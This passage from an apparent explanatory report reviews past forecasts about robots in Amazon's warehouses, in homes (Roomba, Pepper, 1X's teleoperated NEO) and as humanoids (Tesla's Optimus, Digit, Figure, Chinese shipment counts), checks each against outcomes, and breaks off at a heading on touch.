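The stowing row shows how failures reduce the savings. Each cell needs 45 minutes of a person's time an hour, 25 for defects and 20 for its share of the person loading the conveyor, to stow what a person would stow by hand in 55. Cutting defects to 1% would reduce the 45 minutes to about 25. The estimate somewhat understates the savings, because people drop items too and could collect several from the floor at once.

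A robot that makes 400 picks an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails four times for every hour it runs. If it feeds an unstaffed line, and each failure stops the line until a technician arrives 15 minutes later, the line stands still for an hour for every hour it runs. Output falls to about 200 items an hour, half what a person would pick, so the robot is close to worthless there.

If someone nearby can clear each failure in 30 seconds, a robot with the same skill loses only two minutes for every hour it runs and still makes about 387 picks an hour. One person could look after ten such robots with about 20 minutes' work an hour.

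When Vulcan cannot pick an item in one of Amazon's warehouses, software sends the request to a person at another station, and a mobile robot takes the pod there. The extra trip adds to traffic on the floor, so Park and colleagues want the software to spot unsuitable items earlier. A robot that completes 71.5% of its requests can still be useful this way, particularly if it takes the ones that are awkward for people. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots stowed only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster and no longer need stepladders.

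Of the four recurring causes of delay, technical capability and reliability matter most for item picking. Integration also matters, because the shelving pods are suited to human hands and Amazon cannot easily replace them across hundreds of buildings. The price of the robotic arm matters much less, since Amazon could spend $775 million on Kiva.

### What Amazon and others predicted

In May 2019 Scott Anderson, a director of Amazon's robotics operations, told reporters at a Baltimore warehouse that fully automating an order was at least ten years away. The next month Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said at a company conference that he expected grasping to be solved within ten years.

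| Made in | Statement | Due | Score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Full automation is at least ten years off | Not before 2029 | Right so far |
| June 2019 | Grasping will be solved within ten years | 2029 | Open, with no agreed test |
| May 2025 | More Vulcans in the US and Germany, then worldwide | 2026 for the first step | Wider use now expected in 2027 |
| Mid-2025 | As many robots as staff | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
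| 2025 | Amazon avoids hiring more than 160,000 US workers | 2027 | Not yet due, and hard to check |
| Mid-2026 | The number of arms more than doubles | End of 2026 | No final count yet |

Anderson's cautious forecast has held up well. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, was still dismissing the idea of "lights out" warehouses, which run without people, when he spoke to Fortune (2024). But Anderson gave only a minimum time for full automation, so he would also be right if it took fifty years.

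Bezos's forecast is harder to judge because he did not define "solved". If it means a robot can pick most products most of the time, Vulcan is fairly close. If it means matching a person's speed and reliability on nearly everything in a pod, the robots of early 2025 were a long way off, and Amazon has about two and a half years left.

The Vulcan forecast has slipped. Hogg (2025) reported that further rollouts in the United States and Germany would come in 2026, before a global one. Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan was active at only a few sites in November 2025. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon expected to scale up Vulcan in 2027. Amazon may have added some Vulcans in 2026, but the wider rollout looks about a year late, a short delay for a robot forecast.

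The claim about robots matching staff comes from The Independent, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon had about a million robots and 1.56 million employees at the time, so it would have had to add more than 500,000 robots in 18 months. In October 2026 it still had "over 1 million" robots and about 1.5 million workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). The *Journal* may have meant something narrower, since Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* reports only that robots could soon outnumber the workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres.

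The hiring figure comes from internal plans that the *New York Times* obtained. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) summarises the plans, in which Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations and save about 30 cents on each item. Even in 2027, checking the forecast will require an estimate of how many workers Amazon would otherwise have needed. A flat workforce would fit the plan, but slower sales or better software could produce the same result.

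At $25 an hour, a person who stows 243 items an hour costs about 10 cents an item, and one who picks 400 an hour costs about 6 cents. Robots that did all the stowing and picking at no cost would save about 16 cents an item in wages, roughly half the 30-cent target. Amazon would have to save the rest in other work, such as packing and sorting, where items are easier for robots to handle.

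## Robots for the home, 1964–2026

Amazon rebuilt its warehouses to suit its robots, but few people would do the same with their homes. Forecasters have nevertheless been predicting household robots for more than sixty years. In the Delphi survey that Gordon and Helmer ran at RAND, a panel on automation gave 1988 as its median date for the "widespread use of robot services" for collecting refuse, inspecting sewers and working as "household slaves".

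Each expert gave the year by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. About half of such dates should turn out too early, so a short delay would have been little evidence of a bad forecast. But in 1988 hardly anyone owned a robot that did housework, and the first robot vacuum cleaners appeared 13 years later.

The forecast is hard to score because it combines three jobs. City engineers do send camera robots through sewers, though a person usually steers them. Gordon and Helmer may not have expected a robot housekeeper by 1988, since their sketch of the year 2100 includes household robots and fully automated highways. The panel also discussed a law to protect household and service jobs from automation, but rated it undesirable and unlikely to help.

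The survey's experts did better on some other subjects. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts artificial organs among the predictions that came true.

According to Time's *The Futurists* (1966), experts at the Stanford Research Institute imagined mechanical arms that would fetch, cook and serve food in the kitchens of 2000. Programmed robots would wash dishes, vacuum rugs, wash windows and cut the grass. Robots that vacuumed rugs or cut grass went on sale within a few years of 2000, but each did only one job.

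The novelist Isaac Asimov came closer in 1964, when he predicted that robots would be "neither common nor very good" in 2014. According to Gizmodo, he thought a 2014 World's Fair might exhibit a clumsy, slow robot housemaid. Scientific American (2014) credited him with foreseeing household robots that do a single job.

Several companies tried to sell personal robots, such as HERO and RB5X, in the early 1980s. One inventor admitted that the robots could not do anything that took much mechanical or cognitive ability, according to Popular Science's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated*. That ruled out nearly all housework, so the makers suggested using them to entertain guests and teach children.

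### Forecasts from 1999 to 2007

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his timetable on computing power. In his 1999 *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he compared computers with animal brains in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Due | Computing power | Comparable animal | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage |
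| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learn from experience |
| 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a mental model of the world |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reason and generalise |

Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS in the early 2000s and 100,000 MIPS around 2010, ten years ahead of Moravec's schedule. But nobody in 2010 could buy the person-sized robot that he expected to do simple chores. If his estimate of how much computing power the robots needed was right, a shortage of it cannot explain the delay.

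Moravec himself had described the likely obstacle in the 1980s, when he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. CTech's *Why robots aren’t taking over jobs yet* (2024) explains that he thought older skills were harder to copy because they had been through more evolution. His timetable seems to have assumed that engineers would write the missing programs soon after the computers became fast enough.

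The United Nations and IFR made a much shorter-range forecast. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) reported that about 1.2 million domestic robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, were in use at the end of 2004, and that people had bought more than 900,000 entertainment robots. It projected sales of another 7 million from 2005 to 2008.

| Type | Sold by end of 2004 | Forecast for 2005–08 | Sold by end of 2008 | Actual sales, 2005–08 | Actual ÷ forecast |
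|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1.2 million | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 71% |
| Entertainment | 0.9 million | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million | 76% |
| Both | 2.1 million | 7.0 million | 7.2 million | 5.1 million | 73% |

The figures for 2008 come from IFR's 2009 yearbook. Domestic sales were about a million a year by then, so the forecast for those robots was a little over a year early. The forecasters had an advantage because people were already buying the product. Households bought 550,000 domestic robots in 2004, and the forecast required average yearly sales of only about twice that.

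UNECE's dollar forecast was less careful. It valued the 2.5 million entertainment robots at over $4.4 billion, or about $1,760 each, although it described most of them as very low cost.

South Korea's government had a more ambitious plan. The *New York Times* reported in 2006 that every household was to have a robot between 2015 and 2020, while other accounts gave 2013. To make the robots cheaper, the information ministry wanted them to do much of their computing on remote servers over the country's fast broadband network. They would relay messages to parents, teach children English, and sing and dance.

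South Korea missed the 2013 date by a wide margin. By IFR's count, people worldwide bought about 2.7 million household robots that year, enough for only about 15% of South Korea's roughly 18 million households. Robot vacuums were still far from universal there in 2020.

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, mentioned the Korean plan in *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), another *Scientific American* article. He compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s, when hobbyists and small firms built incompatible machines. He wrote that robot programmers usually had to start from scratch, and he expected shared software and cheaper sensors to help the industry grow. Microsoft then sold robot software, so it had a commercial interest in this view.

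Gates gave no date and said it was unclear when, or even whether, the industry would reach critical mass. He quoted a Japan Robot Association forecast that personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. The market researcher IDC put worldwide sales of robot vacuums, the main product, at roughly $9 billion in 2024. The forecast was probably several times too high, though "personal robots" could include other machines.

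Programmers got widely shared robot software within a few years, and sensors became much cheaper. These advances helped research and warehouse robots but did not produce a robot that could tidy a room. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014.

### Robot vacuums

The first robot vacuums went on sale in 2001, and iRobot, a Massachusetts company, introduced the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. Early Roombas drove in spirals, followed walls, and changed direction when they bumped into something, without mapping the room or recognising anything in it. Sensors underneath kept them from falling down stairs.

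This works because floors are flat and dirt does not have to be picked up piece by piece. The robot can also miss spots. If it covers a room at random, the share of the floor it has cleaned is roughly:

share cleaned = 1 − e^(−n)

A cleaning robot that sweeps an area equal to the whole floor cleans about 63% of it, because it covers some patches more than once. Sweeping three times that area cleans 95%. A robot with a 17 cm brush moving at 30 cm a second could do that in a 20-square-metre room in about 20 minutes. If it runs again the next day, it will probably reach most of the remaining 5%.

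Robot vacuums can also fail occasionally without causing much trouble. If one gets stuck under a sofa once a week, its owner spends perhaps half a minute freeing it. A robot that unloads a dishwasher must be much more reliable. With 40 items a day and a 99% success rate, it would drop or mishandle about three a week. At 99.9%, it would still fail about once every 25 days. To fail only once a year, it would need a 99.993% success rate.

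iRobot has placed 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to its co-founder Rodney Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). Its main manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, says it has made and sold more than 20 million robot vacuums. The two figures overlap because Picea made Roombas for iRobot. IDC counted about 20 million robot vacuums shipped worldwide by all makers in 2024. Many of these replaced older ones, so fewer are in use than have been sold.

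#### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot filed for bankruptcy on December 14, 2025, even though the market it had pioneered was growing. Its yearly revenue had fallen from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $682 million in 2024. Chinese companies were selling robots that mapped rooms with lasers, mopped as well as vacuumed, and often cost less.

Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European Union regulators opposed it. Amazon paid a $94 million termination fee, according to TechBriefly (2025). iRobot then cut 31% of its staff, and its founder Colin Angle resigned as chief executive. By the third quarter of 2025, its cash had fallen below $25 million.

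iRobot also had to repay a $200 million loan that it took out in July 2023, with an affiliate of the investment firm Carlyle as agent, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of the court case. The lenders transferred the loan to a subsidiary of Picea in November 2025, when iRobot was close to breaching the loan's conditions. Picea, iRobot's main supplier, thus became its secured lender as well.

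Picea, iRobot's supplier, then became its owner. Under the deal that iRobot (2025) announced, Picea received all the shares in the reorganised company and existing shareholders received nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) put the company's assets and liabilities at $100 million to $500 million each. The court approved the plan on January 22, 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The cases closed on February 25, according to Stretto, which handled the creditors' claims.

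iRobot kept operating throughout, and its apps and product support were expected to continue. The failure was a commercial one, since customers still wanted robot vacuums but could buy them from many other companies. An investor who had correctly forecast millions of home robots in 2002 could still have lost everything by holding iRobot shares to the end.

### Pepper

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, introduced Pepper in 2014 as a personal robot that could read emotions. Pepper was a white plastic figure about 1.2 metres tall, with a wheeled base and a screen on its chest. It talked, gestured and used cameras and microphones to guess people's moods. According to CTech, Pepper was also meant to ease the shortage of elderly-care staff by overseeing medication and keeping people company.

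SoftBank began selling its Pepper robot to Japanese consumers in June 2015 for 198,000 yen, about $1,600, and the first 1,000 sold out within a minute. The standard service plan and insurance added 24,600 yen a month for three years, which brought the total to nearly 1.1 million yen, or about $8,800.

Demand for SoftBank's Pepper robot did not last. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production in 2020, after Foxconn had built only about 27,000. Companies had rented many of them to greet customers, and a 2018 Japanese survey found that only about 15% of business users planned to renew their contracts.

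Pepper mostly did what its engineers designed it to do, which was to roll around, talk and wave. Its hands could not do useful work, and people could get conversation, music and reminders from a phone or, by 2015, from a smart speaker that cost under $200. At half its total cost, Pepper would still have been more than 20 times as expensive as one of these speakers, so price was not the only obstacle.

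Evidence from care homes also suggests that the main problem was a lack of use for the robot. CTech reports that there are almost no robots in British or Japanese nursing homes. Studies indicated that many patients treated social robots like a tablet computer, and that the robots might work only with help from staff who knew the patients. If so, they would do little to relieve a shortage of carers.

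Demand for Pepper would probably have been large if it could have helped someone out of bed or brought them a meal. In that sense its failure also came from the limits of robotics, though improving its existing functions would not have solved the problem.

### What makes homes hard

Factories and warehouses are usually structured environments. The Mailmobile, an office mail cart of the 1970s, followed a chemical line that its owners sprayed on the floor. Popular Science reports that the cart lasted four decades, until its manufacturer stopped supporting it in 2016. Few households would mark out their rooms for a robot or keep every chair in the same place.

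Home layouts also vary far more than warehouse layouts. Homes have stairs, narrow gaps, and cables and toys on the floor, and families move things every day. Brooks objects that the homes in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He has a commercial reason to be sceptical, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he also helped put millions of robots into homes. He knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home.

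Many household objects are soft, fragile or wet. A shirt has no fixed shape, so a robot has to find the sleeves each time it picks one up. A robot also has to grip a glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Amazon's picking robots face similar problems, but software can send difficult items to a person at another station, while at home the resident has to finish the job.

Children and pets make safety harder. Industrial robots can work behind fences, and warehouse managers can train everyone who enters the floor, but a toddler at home may grab a robot's leg. A two-legged robot can also fall on someone. Making it light and slow reduces the danger but limits how much it can lift and how fast it can work.

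A home has no technician on site. One person in a warehouse can look after many robots that each stop occasionally. A home with one robot would need someone nearby to handle the same interruptions, and that person could do the chore instead.

Price is the remaining difficulty, because a home has only a few hours of work a week for the robot. The table values housework at $20 an hour and excludes the cost of repairs and electricity.

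| Machine | Housework saved per week | Yearly value | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 robot vacuum | 1 hour | $1,040 | 3.5 months |
| $20,000 general robot | 1 hour | $1,040 | 19 years |
| $20,000 general robot | 5 hours | $5,200 | 3.8 years |
| $20,000 general robot | 10 hours | $10,400 | 1.9 years |

A robot that did ten hours of housework a week would be a reasonable purchase at $20,000 for a household that could afford it. But most households do their own cleaning, so the robot would save them time rather than money. The last two rows also apply only if the robot works alone and does the job as well as a person.

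### NEO and its remote operators

1X Technologies, a Norwegian-founded company based in California, began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum. It is about 1.65 metres tall, weighs just under 30 kg and has a soft body. Fortune (2025) reported that it can carry about 55 pounds (25 kg) and runs for four hours on a charge.

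1X advertised NEO for chores such as folding laundry, tidying shelves and unloading the dishwasher. According to The Robot Report, the company's list of what NEO would do from the first day was narrower: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights. For chores NEO did not know, owners could schedule a 1X employee to operate it remotely.

Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* ran the best-known independent test of the 1X Neo. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account of the test, in which the robot nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, took two minutes to fold a shirt, and needed more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from a nearby fridge. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout.

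1X said its NEO humanoid would do several tasks by itself on delivery, including fetching items, so its software had to improve a lot. Crowe, in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, praised the robot's design and its performance under remote control, but saw a major gap between what it could do and the autonomous robot that 1X was promising customers for 2026.

Stern tested an early version of NEO, and 1X has since improved the hardware. The hands it showed in July 2026 have tendons, touch sensors and force control, which should help with fragile objects. Vargas (2026) concluded in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. According to OODAloop, 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous.

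1X originally promised the first deliveries of its NEO robot for 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator wearing a headset controlled it.

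Buyers therefore have to let strangers see inside their homes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged this to Stern, according to DroneXL (2025). The company says owners can mark rooms off-limits to the robot and have the software blur people's faces. These controls reduce what an operator sees, but the operator still has to see the dishes or laundry to do the work.

#### What remote operation costs

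Remote operation also undermines the economic case for the robot. If an operator earns $15 an hour, a customer's $499 monthly rent pays for about 33 hours of operator time, or just over an hour a day, with nothing left to cover the robot itself. If NEO takes twice as long as a person to do a chore, the operator's wages come to $30 per hour of housework saved, more than the $20 that hour was worth in the earlier table.

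1X has a reason to accept such losses for a while. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the operators' sessions also train NEO's neural network. If the network learns to do most chores alone, each operator could supervise many robots, and the cost per home would fall. The plan depends on how quickly the need for human help declines, and 1X has not shown this for ordinary homes.

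1X has set a tight production schedule. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the company's new factory can make 10,000 robots in its first year. 1X aims to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

If 10,000 owners each used an operator for an hour a day, 1X would need about 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. With 100,000 owners it would need 12,500, compared with the roughly 200 people who worked at the factory when it opened. To meet its target without hiring that many operators, 1X would have to make NEO largely autonomous by the end of 2027 or give each owner much less help.

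Some home robots are useful even when a person controls them. Hello Robot's Stretch, which cost $18,000 in 2024, is a column on wheels with one arm that can lift objects, hold a phone or brush hair. A disabled person can do things alone by steering Stretch, so its lack of autonomy matters much less. This market is far smaller than the one 1X is aiming at, which is customers who want housework done without having to think about it.

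## Humanoid robots

Most companies that have announced humanoids since 2021 want to put them in factories and warehouses, though 1X sells NEO to households. They argue that a robot shaped like a person could take over a person's job without changes to the workplace. Amazon rebuilt its storage floors around robots that carry shelves, and small manufacturers spend several times the price of a robot arm on fitting it into their work. A humanoid that could do any manual job would avoid most of that expense.

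Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid robot in the early 1970s, and Honda unveiled its walking robot ASIMO in 2000. Honda presented it as a future helper for people who had trouble getting around, and imagined similar robots fighting fires and cleaning up toxic spills, but gave no dates. ASIMO could eventually run, climb stairs and conduct an orchestra, but it appeared mostly in stage shows. Honda stopped developing it in 2018 and ended its regular public shows in March 2022. Sony's smaller 2003 humanoid, QRIO, never went on sale.

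### Musk's dates for Optimus

In August 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a humanoid robot, later named Optimus. He had already seen automation go badly wrong at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. Tesla had filled the factory with robots and conveyors to build the Model 3 car, and it reached its target of 5,000 cars a week about six months late. In April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that humans were underrated. Tesla removed a network of conveyors, much as General Motors had removed unproved technology from its Hamtramck plant.

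Musk has given many dates for Optimus. Those in the table come from several collections, including Morris (2024), Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) and New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker*.

| Said in | Promise | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met |
| 2022 | Ready for production | 2023 | Missed by about three years |
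| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | First deliveries to other companies | 2025 | Missed |
| June 2024 | 1,000 or more at work in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, "hopefully" | 2026 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built, several thousand of them useful | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Early 2025 | 50,000 built | 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
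| 2025 | 500,000 built | 2027 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| October 2025 | Production starts | End of 2026 | Met in October 2026 |
| January 2026 | New version unveiled | March 2026 | Missed |
| October 2026 | Video of tasks nobody programmed | December 2026 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | A useful robot built at scale | Last quarter of 2027 | Not yet due, no quantity given |

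Musk kept his promises about showing a prototype of Tesla's Optimus robot and starting a production line, but he missed every promise about useful work or large numbers of robots that has come due. In June 2024 Tesla said on its official account that two robots were already performing tasks in its factory autonomously, but in January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

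Tesla fell far short of Musk's targets for 2025. He had cut the target from 10,000 robots to 5,000, but Tesla had built only a few hundred nearly eight months into the year, according to *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (Quartz, 2025), which cites The Information. Even 500 would have been only 5% of the January target of 10,000. Foxconn had also reached about 5% of its robot target nine months into 2012.

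Musk's forecast date for delivering humanoid robots to other companies has kept moving back, staying roughly one to two years away. In April 2024 he said 2025, in July 2024 he said 2026, and in October 2026 he said around the end of 2027.

In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that Musk says Optimus is being held back by unsolved problems with its AI, electromechanical design, and reliability, including the need for a robot that does not wear out after a month's use. Musk called the hand the main issue because its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear.

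Tesla designed its Optimus production line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest will limit output. Tesla can buy wheels and windshields for its cars from established suppliers, but Musk told investors that no supply chain existed for Optimus, according to AllMind's transcript.

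Tesla has also stopped giving checkable numbers. Its report for the third quarter of 2026 describes the Fremont line as in "Early Ramp", leaves the box for Optimus capacity blank, and gives no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue. Musk most recently said that Tesla will build a useful Optimus at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but he did not say how many robots it will build (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

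Musk may have had aims besides accuracy when he made his forecasts. When he moved the start of Optimus production to the end of 2026, he also told investors that he was uneasy about building a "robot army" without strong influence over Tesla, according to Longport. Shareholders were about to vote on his pay. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor whose former team members work on Optimus, told The Independent that the robot's walking had improved dramatically but that Musk's timeline was still too optimistic.

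### Shipments have outrun some bank forecasts

Musk's forecasts were far too high, but some banks' shipment forecasts have been too low. At the start of July, Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley had raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000. Checking either number means choosing among several counts of shipments.

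| Source of the count | What it covers | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | Shipments | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | World shipments | Nearly 25,000 |
| IDC | Shipments by Chinese makers (95%) | About 23,700 |
| IDC | Shipments to buyers in China (78%) | About 19,500 |
| Chinese industry committee | Shipments from China | More than 40,000 |

The DIGITIMES count comes from Yu (2026), *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, and the IDC figures come from Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. IDC's two Chinese rows differ by about 4,000 robots because makers in China export some of the robots they build.

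Some of the remaining gap depends on when a robot is counted. Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Some buyers had not formally accepted their robots by year-end. Counting robots built instead of sold would have raised Unitree's total by about 10%.

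The same adjustment would raise IDC's world total only to about 27,000, which is about 13,000 below the committee's figure. Most of that gap probably comes from disagreement about whether to count machines such as wheeled robots, half-size robots and cheap models for schools as humanoids. The committee did not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot check this.

The 2025 counts disagree in the same way. IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold worldwide for industrial and professional use. Unitree's 5,215 and the 1,079 full-size humanoids that UBTECH sold would leave only about 700 for all other makers combined, but Agibot, the largest maker in IDC's count, had built about 5,000 by the end of that year. IFR's figure must therefore exclude many robots that the makers count.

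Morgan Stanley's first forecast, 28,000 robots, was too low by almost any count. The committee's figure passed that number within six months. By IDC's figures, Chinese makers needed to ship only about 4,300 more robots in the second half of the year to reach it, and buyers in China needed to receive about 8,500 more. The revised forecast is closer. If shipments held steady in the second half, IDC's full-year figure would be 47,500 for Chinese makers and 39,000 for buyers in China.

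Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026 is harder to meet. By IDC's count, shipments in the second half of the year would have to be 2.6 times those in the first. That is possible, since the ratio seems to have been about the same in 2025. A Chinese industry report put the country's 2025 shipments at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. IDC's growth figure implies that about 4,700 of them shipped in the first half, which leaves about 12,300 for the second. The comparison is rough because it combines counts from two sources.

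Longer forecasts assume that such growth will continue. IDC expects more than 750,000 shipments by 2030. If that is the total for 2030 alone, shipments must more than double every year from 17,000 in 2025. The number of robots in American factories grew 47% a year in the early 1980s. Tani's curve extended that growth and predicted about five times as many robots as there were in 1990. Whether humanoid forecasts overshoot in the same way depends on who is buying the robots.

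### What the shipped robots do

IDC found that about 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. At the data centres, people operate robots to record movements for training AI models.

As that share fell, the number of robots in other uses rose about tenfold, from about 760 (the remaining 16.2%) in the first half of 2025 to about 7,750 (the remaining 31%) in the first half of 2026. These robots went into manufacturing, shops, logistics and tourism, so they include machines that greet customers, as many Peppers did. They also include factory robots on trial. The number doing paid production work is therefore smaller than 7,750, probably much smaller.

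Demand from laboratories and data-collection centres can support a few good years of humanoid sales, but it does not show that factories would buy the robots for the work they do. Buying robots to collect data is also partly a bet by the industry and governments on future robots, and the buyers could stop if training on the data gives disappointing results.

Zhan Kun of the humanoid maker Agibot said the main obstacle to commercial use was finding more jobs in which the robots make commercial sense, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). He did not think manufacturing capacity was the problem. Agibot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 humanoids but six months to build the next 10,000.

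Even so, Agibot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. According to IDC, it shipped just over 8,600 in the first half, so it would need to ship at least 31,000 in the second, more than three times as many. If it succeeded, its shipments alone would roughly match Morgan Stanley's revised forecast for all of China.

### Humanoids at work

In the best-documented workplaces, humanoids do simple handling jobs. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, carries plastic totes, which have a standard shape and are easy to grip. Like Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, it does not have to recognise the products it moves.

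Agility reported in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, about 17 months after starting there in mid-2024. A person moving one tote every 30 seconds (an illustrative pace) would move 960 in an eight-hour shift and 100,000 in about five months. Digit's lower rate could reflect a shortage of totes or a slow robot, so the total doesn't show how fast Digit can work.

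Toyota has since signed a commercial deal to use Digit at the Ontario plant where it builds the RAV4, according to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. The deal matters because Toyota is paying for the work, but neither Toyota nor Digit's maker has released figures on hours, output or human interventions that would show whether the robots save money.

Figure, a Californian company, has published more about its trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) credits the robots with more than 1,250 operating hours and with "producing 30,000 cars". The second claim overstates their role, because they loaded parts for those cars while BMW's workers and other machines did nearly everything else.

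Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, three per car, in 1,250 hours of operation over 11 months. Those hours are less than two-thirds of a full-time worker's year. The robots averaged about 72 parts an hour, a little over half of the 129 or so they would have loaded at Figure's target of three parts per 84-second cycle, perhaps because the line did not always need parts or because the early months went slowly.

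Figure also set targets of more than 99% accuracy and no interventions in a shift. A robot could meet the first target and still miss the second. At 72 parts an hour, it would handle 720 parts in a ten-hour shift, and a 1% failure rate would mean about seven failures. To need a person less than once a shift, it would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time or fix most of its own mistakes. Figure said the forearm broke down most, which fits Musk's complaint about the hands, since much of a robot hand's machinery sits in the forearm.

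BMW is extending its humanoid trials to a plant in Leipzig. In China, UBTECH's Walker S robots have sorted, carried, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. UBTECH told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that its latest model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

A robot that works at 40% of a person's pace can still pay for itself if it runs long enough, since it does eight hours of a person's work in 20 hours. UBTECH's 2025 revenue from full-size humanoids was about 760,000 yuan per robot, or roughly $110,000, though that includes some services. If such a robot replaced one American worker who costs $50,000 a year, it would recover its price in 2.2 years. If it replaced a worker earning the 28 yuan an hour that Foxconn paid in Zhengzhou, it would take nearly 14 years. Neither estimate includes upkeep, installation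 or the wages of anyone who watches the robot.

Agibot's test at Longcheer Technology, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, is the most relevant factory result of 2026. For six days in June, eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved tablets around the clock, for a total of at most 1,152 robot-hours. They positioned the tablets to within 1 mm, and Agibot says they told good tablets from faulty ones with 100% accuracy. Agibot did not report how often a robot dropped a tablet or needed help, or how many tablets it handled in an hour.

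Integrating the first workstation took about four months, though Agibot says it then copied the set-up in one to two weeks. If that holds in other factories, it would be an advantage over conventional robot systems, whose grippers, fixtures and programs often fit only one job.

Ordinary robots compete with humanoids for the same work. General Motors has installed about 50 collaborative arms from Fanuc to attach body panels at Factory Zero in Detroit, the former Hamtramck plant where its 260 robots caused a lot of trouble in 1985.

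### The technical dispute

Rodney Brooks, who founded Rethink and now makes wheeled warehouse robots, argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training robots, had called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

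#### Touch

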